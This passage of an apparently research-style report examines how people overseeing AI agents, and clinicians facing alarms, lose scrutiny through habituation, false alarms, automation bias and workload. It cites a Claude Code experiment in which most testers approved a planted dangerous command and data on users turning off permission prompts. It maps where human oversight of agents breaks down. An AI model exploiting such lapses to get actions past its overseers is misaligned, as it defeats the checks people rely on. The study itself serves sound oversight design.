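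Easy checking may explain why a study of real air traffic control found no cry-wolf effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, 47 percent of which were false. At the facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late, and they often acted before the alert appeared. Controllers can watch the aircraft on radar, so they already have much of the evidence. The study also covered only five facilities, too few to rule out a modest effect. The students who could not check are probably a better comparison for a parent who sees only the type of concern.

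People sometimes ignore even reliable alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants looking for road hazards ignored the warnings whether or not they were highly reliable. The participants could see the road for themselves, so they may have had little use for the sounds. Making alerts more accurate may not help if people don't need them.

### Looking for something rare

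Unlike a typical false alarm, an approval request raises a reasonable question, but the answer is nearly always yes, and that alone makes people worse at noticing when it should be no. In a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, and that it is hard to reduce.

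There are at least two explanations. The title of Caruso, Fox and colleagues' *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) refers to shifts in the searcher's criterion, which is how much evidence someone needs before reporting a target. People who rarely find a target may demand more evidence. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to mind wandering. They tested 60 members of the public with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. Feedback on missed targets should help with criterion shifts, and something that brings the person's attention back to the task should help with mind wandering.

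If one payment in 500 is wrong, errors are five times rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment. An owner who looks at every request could still miss a substantial share of the errors. The 30 percent figure may not apply, because comparing an account number with an invoice is different from searching a picture, and a written checklist could make the comparison more reliable. But an owner who takes a quick look at each payment and finds no errors can't conclude that there are none.

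### Trusting the machine's output

People who expect alarms to be false ignore them. Automation bias leads to the opposite error, trusting alarms too readily. Complacency is a related failure to monitor a system that normally works well. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey treated automation bias and complacency as overlapping problems in how people divide their attention, and found both in experts as well as novices.

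Among students who could check the alarms in the chemical-plant experiments, those whose alarms were true only 10 percent of the time made the right decision on 98 percent of them. Those whose alarms were true 70 percent of the time made the right decision on only 82 percent, because they checked less and sent more good containers for rework. Students were more willing to risk obeying a false alarm than ignoring a true one, even though the payment scheme penalised both errors equally.

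AI agents give people further reasons to skip the check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Someone who sees a system's answer before forming their own is also more likely to agree with it. A shop owner who reads a well-written payment reminder may never ask whether the customer owes the money.

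Automation bias also affects how people interpret the absence of an alert. In a version of the plant experiment with a heavier workload, one group's detector gave a green light to many faulty containers. Students could press a button to see the right answer, but they did so for only about 30 percent of the containers with a green light, even though about 28 percent of those containers were faulty. Parents make a similar mistake when they take the absence of alerts as proof that all is well, and they have no equally simple way to check.

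### Having too little time

People may also skip a check they know they should make, because they have something else to do. Manzey and colleagues tested this in the experiment with the heavier workload, in which 60 students had to replace coolant in the simulated plant, do the arithmetic and handle the alarms. When only 10 percent of alarms were true, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90 percent. When 70 percent were true, students mostly obeyed them without checking. Checking remained the most common response only when 30 or 50 percent were true.

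Busy people therefore made both kinds of error more often, dismissing alarms with a poor record and obeying those with a good one. Adding a task changed their behaviour much more than lengthening the check did. For a school principal, freeing half an hour from other duties might do more good than making each alert a few seconds quicker to read. The experiment doesn't show whether this holds for harder checks, such as finding a student and calling a parent. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss's dissertation on the same 138 students as the 1995 article, found that the difficulty of the main task had only a modest effect on how often they answered alarms.

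An agent may also generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Even an alert, well-informed person may have to approve most of them unread.

### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Ignoring alerts may be sensible if most are false and checking takes time, though all these explanations can make the person sound at fault. The easiest way to assess this argument is to compare the time spent checking alerts with the harm from missing a real one.

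Suppose first that the person cannot check and must either act on the alert or ignore it. Let *p* be the precision, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *L* the loss from ignoring a true one. Acting costs less on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

In the plant experiments, ignoring a true alarm and acting on a false one each lost students two points, so they did best by ignoring alarms that were true less than half the time. If ignoring a true alarm is ten times as bad as acting on a false one, acting is worthwhile whenever more than about 9 percent of alarms are true. Manzey and colleagues consider it rational to ignore alarms only if misses are not dramatically worse than false alarms.

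When the person can check, examining an alert is worthwhile if *pdL* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost of examining it and *d* is the chance that doing so prevents the loss. Take the owner who receives 30 approval requests a day, with these invented figures:

- Each check takes one minute, and the owner's time is worth €30 an hour, so a check costs €0.50.
- One payment in 500 is wrong, with an average loss of €100.
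- The owner spots half of the wrong payments.

A check then saves an average of (1/500) × 0.5 × €100, or €0.10. It costs the owner five times that, so the owner can reasonably press yes without checking.

Now suppose that one request in 20,000 would also send €40,000 to a fraudster. With the same chance of spotting it, each check saves another €1.00 on average. That brings the average saving to €1.10 per check, against a cost of €0.50, so the owner should check after all. If the loss would put the firm out of business, the owner has even more reason to check.

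The owner won't learn this from experience, because at about 7,500 requests a year, there is a 69 percent chance that a whole year passes without a fraudulent one. In such a year, the owner would spend 125 hours on checks, prevent a few hundred euros of small losses, and conclude that checking was a waste of time. That conclusion would be wrong, even though it fit everything the owner had seen. The argument for ignoring requests therefore holds only when someone has limited the largest possible loss, for instance by capping what the agent can pay.

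A parent stands to lose so much that alerts deserve a response even if most are false. If only 4 percent were real, a parent would have about 25 difficult conversations for each real crisis, and few families would ever receive that many alerts. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains the body's defences in the same way, arguing that pain and anxiety often arise when they aren't needed because they usually do much less harm than they can prevent.

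Nesse's principle applies only when the response to an alert takes little effort and does little harm if the alert is false. Asking a teenager how things are going fits that description, although a parent who asks angrily may damage trust. Calling the police can do serious harm, as the arrest of the 13-year-old in Tennessee shows. A low-precision alert can be reason enough to find out more, even when it doesn't justify drastic action.

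### When the person cannot judge the content

A bookkeeper who sees an odd payment can examine the invoice, but an owner asked to approve a change to the firm's computer settings may understand every word and still not know whether it is safe. The owner can judge only by how the system's earlier requests turned out. If they turned out well, approving the next one is a reasonable guess, but it makes the firm no safer than if the agent had gone ahead without asking.

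The record is also weak evidence about rare errors, as with the 300 correct payments in the earlier example. It can also understate how many errors occurred, because a lay overseer may not notice them.

People often see too few alerts to judge how reliable they are. In the earlier example with human reviewers, 62 percent of parents' alerts were real, but 38 percent of families would still find that their first alert was false and might then dismiss the second. The plant students had 100 practice trials with feedback and then saw the detector's true error rates, but a parent may have only one confusing evening to learn from. Someone who ignores an alert also loses the chance to find out whether it was real.

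Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer works in an unfamiliar programming language. Similarly, a counselor may respond well to a suicide alert but be no better than a parent at judging whether the software that sent it is reliable.

Manzey and colleagues recommend clear, binding instructions instead of individual judgement when people can't check an alarm and a miss would be very harmful. Pilots follow such instructions for collision-avoidance alarms. A family could decide in advance that any self-harm alert means a calm conversation the same day, so the parent doesn't have to judge how likely the alert is to be correct.

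### Telling the causes apart

A log of when each escalation arrived, how long the person spent on it and what they decided can help identify why they stopped examining alerts. But several causes may act at once, and some look alike in a log. An owner who approves within two seconds might be habituated, overtrusting or late for a meeting, so it also helps to ask them, and to see whether their behavior changes when the workload or the message changes.

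| Cause | Telltale pattern | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Vigilance decrement** | Detection falls during one long session and recovers after an interruption | Shorter sessions, breaks, feedback |
| **Habituation** | Attention falls with each similar message, partly recovers overnight, and returns when the message looks different | Fewer repeats; a distinct appearance for serious messages |
| **Cry-wolf effect** | Responses fall as the share of false alarms rises, even when the person is rested | Higher precision; an easy way to check |
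| **Rare targets** | The person looks at each case but misses the few bad ones | Planted tests with feedback; automatic checks for known errors |
| **Automation bias** | The person accepts wrong output from a system that is usually right, and checks less as it improves | Evidence from outside the system; forming a view before seeing its answer |
| **Lack of time** | Checks get shorter on busy days and longer on quiet ones | Fewer escalations, protected time, someone to share the work |
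| **Reasonable neglect** | The person ignores cheap, reversible cases and examines expensive ones | Stop asking about the cheap cases; cap the largest possible loss |
| **No means of judging** | Decisions follow the system's past record and hardly vary with the content | A fixed rule for what to do, or a person who can judge |

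## How quickly scrutiny falls

People who receive many similar escalations start paying less attention within the first few. In one large experiment, their catch rate was about 70 percent lower after 50 approval requests than at the start. Over weeks and months the decline is usually slower, and some attention returns overnight. These findings come from software testers, students, clinicians and programmers, not from parents or shop owners. Few researchers have tracked the same kind of decision over repeated exposures, which is necessary to measure how quickly attention declines.

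### Within one session

The largest experiment concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Before the agent runs a command on the user's computer, it can show a permission prompt asking the user to approve that command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage.

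The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
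|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers stopped 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so they did worst where a second check would have been most useful. The commands that got past the software may also have looked more harmless to people.

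Testers caught the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it came early in the session and about 5 percent of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts. This decline explains only a small part of the failures, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. If a break or some other remedy had kept all 1,053 testers at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still approved the other 874.

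The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a dangerous command could not have destroyed anything they cared about. People protecting their own files might look more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the fastest clickers, some of the difference between the groups existed before anyone's attention fell. Two figures also can't show whether the catch rate declined steadily or dropped suddenly.

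Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for its individual and team subscribers. With 1,053 testers, chance could shift the overall catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. An independent group would still need to repeat the experiment with different commands and testers to show how much the result depends on them.

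In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues followed up their experiment on changed dialog text by comparing people who had seen the dialog a few times with people who had seen it often. Those who had seen it often were about a third as likely to respond to the change. Anthropic's figure fell by about the same proportion, from 17 to 5 percent, although the tasks were quite different.

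Attention begins to fall long before the fiftieth message. In another brain-scan study by Anderson and colleagues, visual activity dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

In a 2019 experiment, also titled *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance and colleagues measured how people's behaviour changed over a similarly short period. They asked 600 people recruited online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, participants had to click away a notification about their score. The time this took fell steeply and levelled off after about four notifications.

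Each participant then saw one other message, either after the first picture or after 14 of these notifications. Some saw a browser warning, which looked much like the notifications, that a website wanted to know their location. Based on the published odds, about 25 percent allowed this when the warning came after the first picture, and about 46 percent when it came after the 14 notifications. The increase was similar but less certain for a warning about installing a browser extension. There was no significant change for two messages that looked quite different from the notifications.

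To check whether general tiredness was the cause, the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck. That group took about as long to respond after 14 notifications as after none, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

This experiment may help explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly from the start. A tester who had clicked through similar boxes for years could have been habituated before the session began. The testers may also have failed to recognise the commands as dangerous, and Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between these two causes.

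### Over days and weeks

An owner rarely handles a month's requests in one sitting, so it matters whether attention recovers between sessions. Vance and colleagues showed 15 people the same 40 security warnings four times a day for five days while tracking their eyes. On the first day, the participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on each warning. The average fell to 8.1 on the second day and 7.4 by the fifth, so more than half of the decline had happened by the second day. The researchers' estimates imply that participants recovered roughly half of each day's loss overnight.

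Their three-week field experiment is the closest match to a lay overseer's situation, because people received a few warnings a day on their own phones. Every weekday, students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Before starting, students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions, and the instructions warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

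The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday, or about 70 in total. At the start, they rejected 87 percent of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76 percent. About two-thirds of the first group's decline therefore depended on the warnings looking alike. Boredom with the study can't easily explain the difference, since both groups did the same task for the same reward.

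The students did much better at first than Anthropic's testers. They missed 13 percent of the risky apps at the start and 45 percent at the end, so about 70 percent of their misses at the end came from the fall in scrutiny. For testers who saw a dangerous command late in a session, that share was about 13 percent.

Two differences between the experiments probably matter. The students knew which four permissions to look for, while the testers had to recognise the danger themselves. Over a third of the students' warnings also contained a forbidden permission, whereas each tester saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. An owner who knows to reject "any payment to a new account" is more like the students, except that bad payments are far rarer than the risky apps were.

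Even with clear instructions, a high share of real dangers and fewer than five warnings a day, the students were accepting nearly half of the risky apps within three weeks. Installing one had no visible bad effect, because the researchers had made sure all the apps were safe. A small business owner's mistakes often have no immediate effect either.

### Repeated reminders to clinicians

Hospitals and clinics have used computer reminders long enough for researchers to run much longer studies. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined three and a half years of records for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York City. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, or about 17 per working day, about matters such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and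 accepted about 19 percent of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the software's alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

Clinicians accepted a 30 percent smaller share of reminders for each additional reminder they received per visit, so two more would roughly halve the acceptance rate. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient was five percentage points higher. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

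These figures compare clinicians with one another, so they can't show how quickly any one person's responses declined. To measure change over time, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each, using monthly acceptance rates from 46 clinicians. Only one reminder followed the pattern they expected, with acceptance peaking at first and then falling. It was for flu vaccination in people over 65, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

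This result seems to conflict with the experiments on security warnings, but the clinicians were already getting thousands of other reminders in the same software, so they may have given a new one little attention from the first day. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure could have hidden a decline. In their records, a clinician's first response to a reminder about a patient also often predicted the later ones. The chance of dismissing it later was 88 percent if the clinician had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52 percent if the clinician had accepted it. Some of that consistency may be habit, and some may be good judgement, for example when a patient keeps refusing a vaccine.

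*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) found a slow decline in physicians' responses to alerts. For 36 weeks, 178 physicians received alerts in their patients' electronic records about a clinical trial that was recruiting participants. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first, that the rate fell by 2.7 percent every two weeks before levelling off, and that it was still 35 percent in the final week. If the rate had kept falling at that pace, it would have taken about a year to halve.

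Neither study shows whether the clinicians overlooked anything important. A doctor can read a reminder carefully and dismiss it for a good reason, so a falling acceptance rate is only indirect evidence of falling scrutiny. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in most of the 22 systematic reviews of clinician alerts they examined. Only three reviews reported how often clinicians were right or wrong to dismiss an alert. Only one defined a measure of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Most published override rates have no baseline, so they can't show alert fatigue under this definition.

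### Over months of reviewing AI-written code

Programmers who review an AI agent's work do something similar to a business owner approving drafts. On the website GitHub, an agent can submit a *pull request*, a proposed change to a program's code. A human reviewer may approve it, ask for changes or only comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. These reviewers wrote a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

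The researchers sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into ten equal groups. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of pull requests in the first group and 42.4 percent in the last. The share on which they requested changes halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Their comments on specific lines of code fell 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Approvals rose less, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, when Yu and colleagues simply compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. This is probably the safer figure for a typical reviewer, because a few very active people supplied many of the reviews and could have strongly influenced the deciles. Between the two halves, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so and 20 percent did not change. Half of the reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, so for many people the shift happened over a small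 number of decisions.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Justified trust.** The agents' earlier work was good, so reviewers reasonably expected the next piece to be good as well.
- **Workload.** Reviewers had a growing backlog and eventually approved pull requests to clear it.
- **Habituation.** After many good experiences, reviewers approved by reflex and inspected the code less.

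The researchers favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, while those whose approval rates stayed about the same commented as much as before. The researchers think a reviewer who had only become more trusting would still inspect the code as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads good code carefully may find nothing to comment on. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as careful.

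All four of the main agents were updated during 2025, so approvals may have risen because the code improved rather than because scrutiny fell. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, but they tested whether approvals rose with the calendar date or with each reviewer's experience. Experience predicted approvals better, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. Individual reviewers may still have learned to give the agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, and so received better code.

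Reviewers came to approve a larger share of pull requests from AI agents but a smaller share of those from people. In January 2025, they approved 30.7 percent of the agents' pull requests and 37.8 percent of those from people in the same projects. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1 percent, about ten points below the rate for agents. The size of the agents' pull requests hardly changed, so smaller changes do not explain the rise in their approvals.

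The typical wait between a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This figure includes the time the request spent waiting for someone to open it, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean reviewers read more carefully. Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably had longer queues and spent less time on the code itself.

The study shows that people object less to an AI agent's work as they gain experience with it, but it can't show how many extra mistakes they let through. Anthropic's experiment could count mistakes because every planted command was dangerous. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

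### People who switch the requests off

Some users turn off some or all approval requests. In Claude Code, they can write an *allow-rule*, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking, or choose bypass mode, which turns off approval requests for the session. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

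A narrow allow-rule, such as one that lets an agent list the files in a folder, can be sensible, but most of these rules were much broader. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. It also found that 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

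People often do this to get rid of the interruptions. Of the 16 AI agent users surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read the prompts carefully. The sample was small and recruited through university departments and LinkedIn, but the larger figures from Anthropic point the same way.

Automatic approval removes the person from every decision it covers, including the rare dangerous one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. People are more likely to write a report after something goes wrong, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm. In 31 reports, the prompt had not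 given the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

Claude Code users who keep permission prompts on approve 97 percent of them. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users still push back on larger requests, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or they may want something different from what Claude proposed.

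Companies are also removing requests. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. A shop owner on one of those plans will get fewer requests without changing any settings, and may not realise which decisions they are no longer asked to make.

No comparable figures exist for parents or schools. A parent can mute an app's notifications, which has much the same effect as an allow-rule, but the company that sends the alerts may never find out.

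### An estimate for lay overseers

The studies measured different things, so the percentages in this table are comparable only within each row.

| Timescale | People | Measure | At first | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minutes, 14 notifications** | Online participants | Allowed a website to see their location | 25% | 46% | *The Fog of Warnings* |
| **One session, 50 or more prompts** | 1,053 software testers | Stopped a dangerous command | 17% | 5% | Anthropic |
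| **Five days** | 15 adults in a brain scanner | Points looked at on each warning | 9.1 | 7.4 | Vance and colleagues |
| **Three weeks, about 70 warnings** | Students whose warnings looked the same | Rejected risky apps | 87% | 55% | Vance and colleagues |
| **36 weeks** | 178 physicians | Responded to alerts about a clinical trial | About 50% | 35% | Embi and Leonard |
| **Six months or more** | 46 clinicians | Accepted six new reminders | Varied | No general decline | Ancker and colleagues |
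| **Seven months** | 400 code reviewers | Approved AI-written code | 27.9% | 42.4% | Yu and colleagues |

Scrutiny seems to depend more on how many similar messages someone has seen than on how many months have passed. Experience predicted the code reviewers' approvals better than the date did, and clinicians' acceptance of reminders varied with how many they received and how often the reminders were repeated. Anthropic's testers saw about as many messages in a single session as the students saw over three weeks. The testers' catch rate fell by about 70 percent of its initial value, and the students' by about 37 percent. The breaks between the students' warnings may have helped, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

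A lay overseer who receives similar approval requests every day might therefore lose between a third and two-thirds of their initial catch rate over the first 50 to 70 requests. An owner who gets 30 requests a day would reach that point on the second or third day. At five a day, it would take two to three weeks. This is a rough guess from two experiments on other people. The initial catch rate is even harder to predict, since it was 17 percent in one experiment and 87 percent in the other.

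Suppose the owner in the earlier example, who gets 30 payment requests a day, starts out catching half of the wrong ones. By the estimate, the catch rate would fall to between 17 and 33 percent after two or three days. The first wrong request would arrive after about 17 working days on average, when most of the decline would already have happened. A trial in which the owner checks the first day's requests carefully would be little help in predicting how they will handle the first wrong one.

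Scrutiny would probably fall faster if the requests all looked alike, arrived in long batches or interrupted urgent work. A prominent "always allow" button could end the checking on the first day. An owner who doesn't understand the requests may not check them carefully even at first, like the testers who approved the dangerous command early in a session. Gaps between requests and a short written list of what to refuse should slow the decline. Owners may also stay alert longer when their own money is at stake, but none of these studies tested that.

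Experiments with ordinary AI assistants are usually too short to show how quickly scrutiny falls. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), for example, participants supervised an assistant that sorted their email and calendar and got them to the airport. The task covered 18 actions over one simulated day, and the study took about 15 minutes. A better test would follow shop owners through several weeks of real requests and plant a harmless error at different points.

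School staff get escalations much less often. A counselor who receives three or four alerts a month would take about a year and a half to see 70 of them, and a principal in Lawrence who gets one every five days would take nearly a year. Attention has time to recover between alerts, so the count probably overstates the decline. Staff may still learn to distrust the alerts if most are false, possibly after only a few.

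Parents rarely get safety alerts, so the other notifications on their phones matter more. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of about 40,000 Android users, who received an average of 26 notifications a day. At that rate, a parent whose first safety alert comes after two years will have received about 19,000 other notifications by then.

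## What hospitals, security teams and content moderators show

The monitor beside an intensive-care bed sounds about seven times as many alarms a day as the average Android user gets notifications, and the nurse who hears them may also be looking after another patient. Researchers have counted these alarms, timed the responses and, in some cases, judged whether the responses were right. Because they studied trained staff with colleagues nearby, their evidence only partly applies to parents and shop owners.

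### Alarms at the bedside

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors track heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. The 461 patients set off more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. About 380,000 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse caring for two patients would hear about 187 in a 12-hour shift, or one every four minutes.

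Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8 percent were false. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. The share of false alarms ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97 percent for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 45 percent of the alarms, so the overall share could be quite different in another month.

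Even a correct alarm often needs no response. Monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and 502 were real. Of the real alarms, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Nurses therefore heard roughly 300 of these alarms for each one that called for treatment.

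Hospital researchers usually call an alarm non-actionable if it is false or needs no response. Earlier studies put the non-actionable share at 72 to 99 percent, and more recent reviews at up to 94 percent, according to *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026). The problem extends beyond intensive care and rich countries. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) gives figures of up to 152 alarms per child per day on ordinary wards, with as few as 1 percent clinically important. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87 percent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Many had probably stopped before a nurse could reach the cot.

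Staff could have prevented some of the San Francisco alarms by changing the monitors' settings. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because the patient's usual heart rate was just above the default limit. The nurse could have raised the limit but did not. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on, although the manufacturer requires it.

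Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death that the American press publicised in 2010. The patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### How quickly nurses respond

Nurses in one study took an average of seven minutes to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. The study, described in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, used 551 hours of video of 100 patients and 38 nurses. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*.

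The hospital concluded that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, the seven-minute average mostly reflects good judgement about what could wait. The monitors may have helped, since nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, which the monitors had already identified as the most serious. Fifty alarms are too few to show how often a nurse arrives dangerously late.

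The same videos show some signs of fatigue. Nurses responded a little more slowly with each hour of a shift, and those with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. The experienced nurses may have become less sensitive to alarms over the years, or learned which ones they could safely leave. Nurses also responded more slowly when a family member was at the bedside, perhaps because they were relying on the relative, who was untrained, to call out if something looked wrong.

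More alarms seem to delay responses to minor problems much more than to serious ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025). Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that 50 more alarms an hour would add about ten seconds to the response to a low-severity alarm and less than half a second to the response to a high-severity one. But a nurse can confirm an alarm without checking the patient, so these times may make the responses look better than they were.

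*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how well intensive-care nurses responded to alarms. The researchers counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Before the researchers introduced their manual, nurses responded effectively to 38.9 percent of alarms. The other responses included silencing an alarm without investigating it, which may have been harmless if the alarm was false.

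Most research on alarm fatigue doesn't observe how staff respond to alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that 16 used questionnaires, while only six measured alarms or behaviour directly. A nurse who reports feeling worn out by alarms may still answer every important one. This may be one reason the findings on experience conflict: one study in the review found more fatigue among staff with over ten years' experience, and others found less. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), 70 German nurses answered a questionnaire, and those who worked more than eight days a month reported no significantly greater fatigue than those who worked fewer. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly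 it depends on the number of alarms.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn about an allergy, a risky combination or a dose that is too high. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts in the 23 studies reviewed by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that override rates have stayed high for 20 years and gives a rate of 92 percent for 7,098 alerts about drug combinations at one hospital.

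Clinicians can have good reasons to override an alert, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out, so many researchers have asked pharmacists or doctors to check overrides against guidelines and patients' records. The share of overrides these reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent across studies.

Alert types differ so much that an overall average hides the most useful result. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study of 157,483 alerts on about two million prescriptions. Clinicians overrode just over half of the alerts, and reviewers judged 53 percent of the overrides appropriate. About a quarter of all alerts therefore ended in an inappropriate override. The last column is calculated from the results Poly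 and colleagues give for each type.

| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
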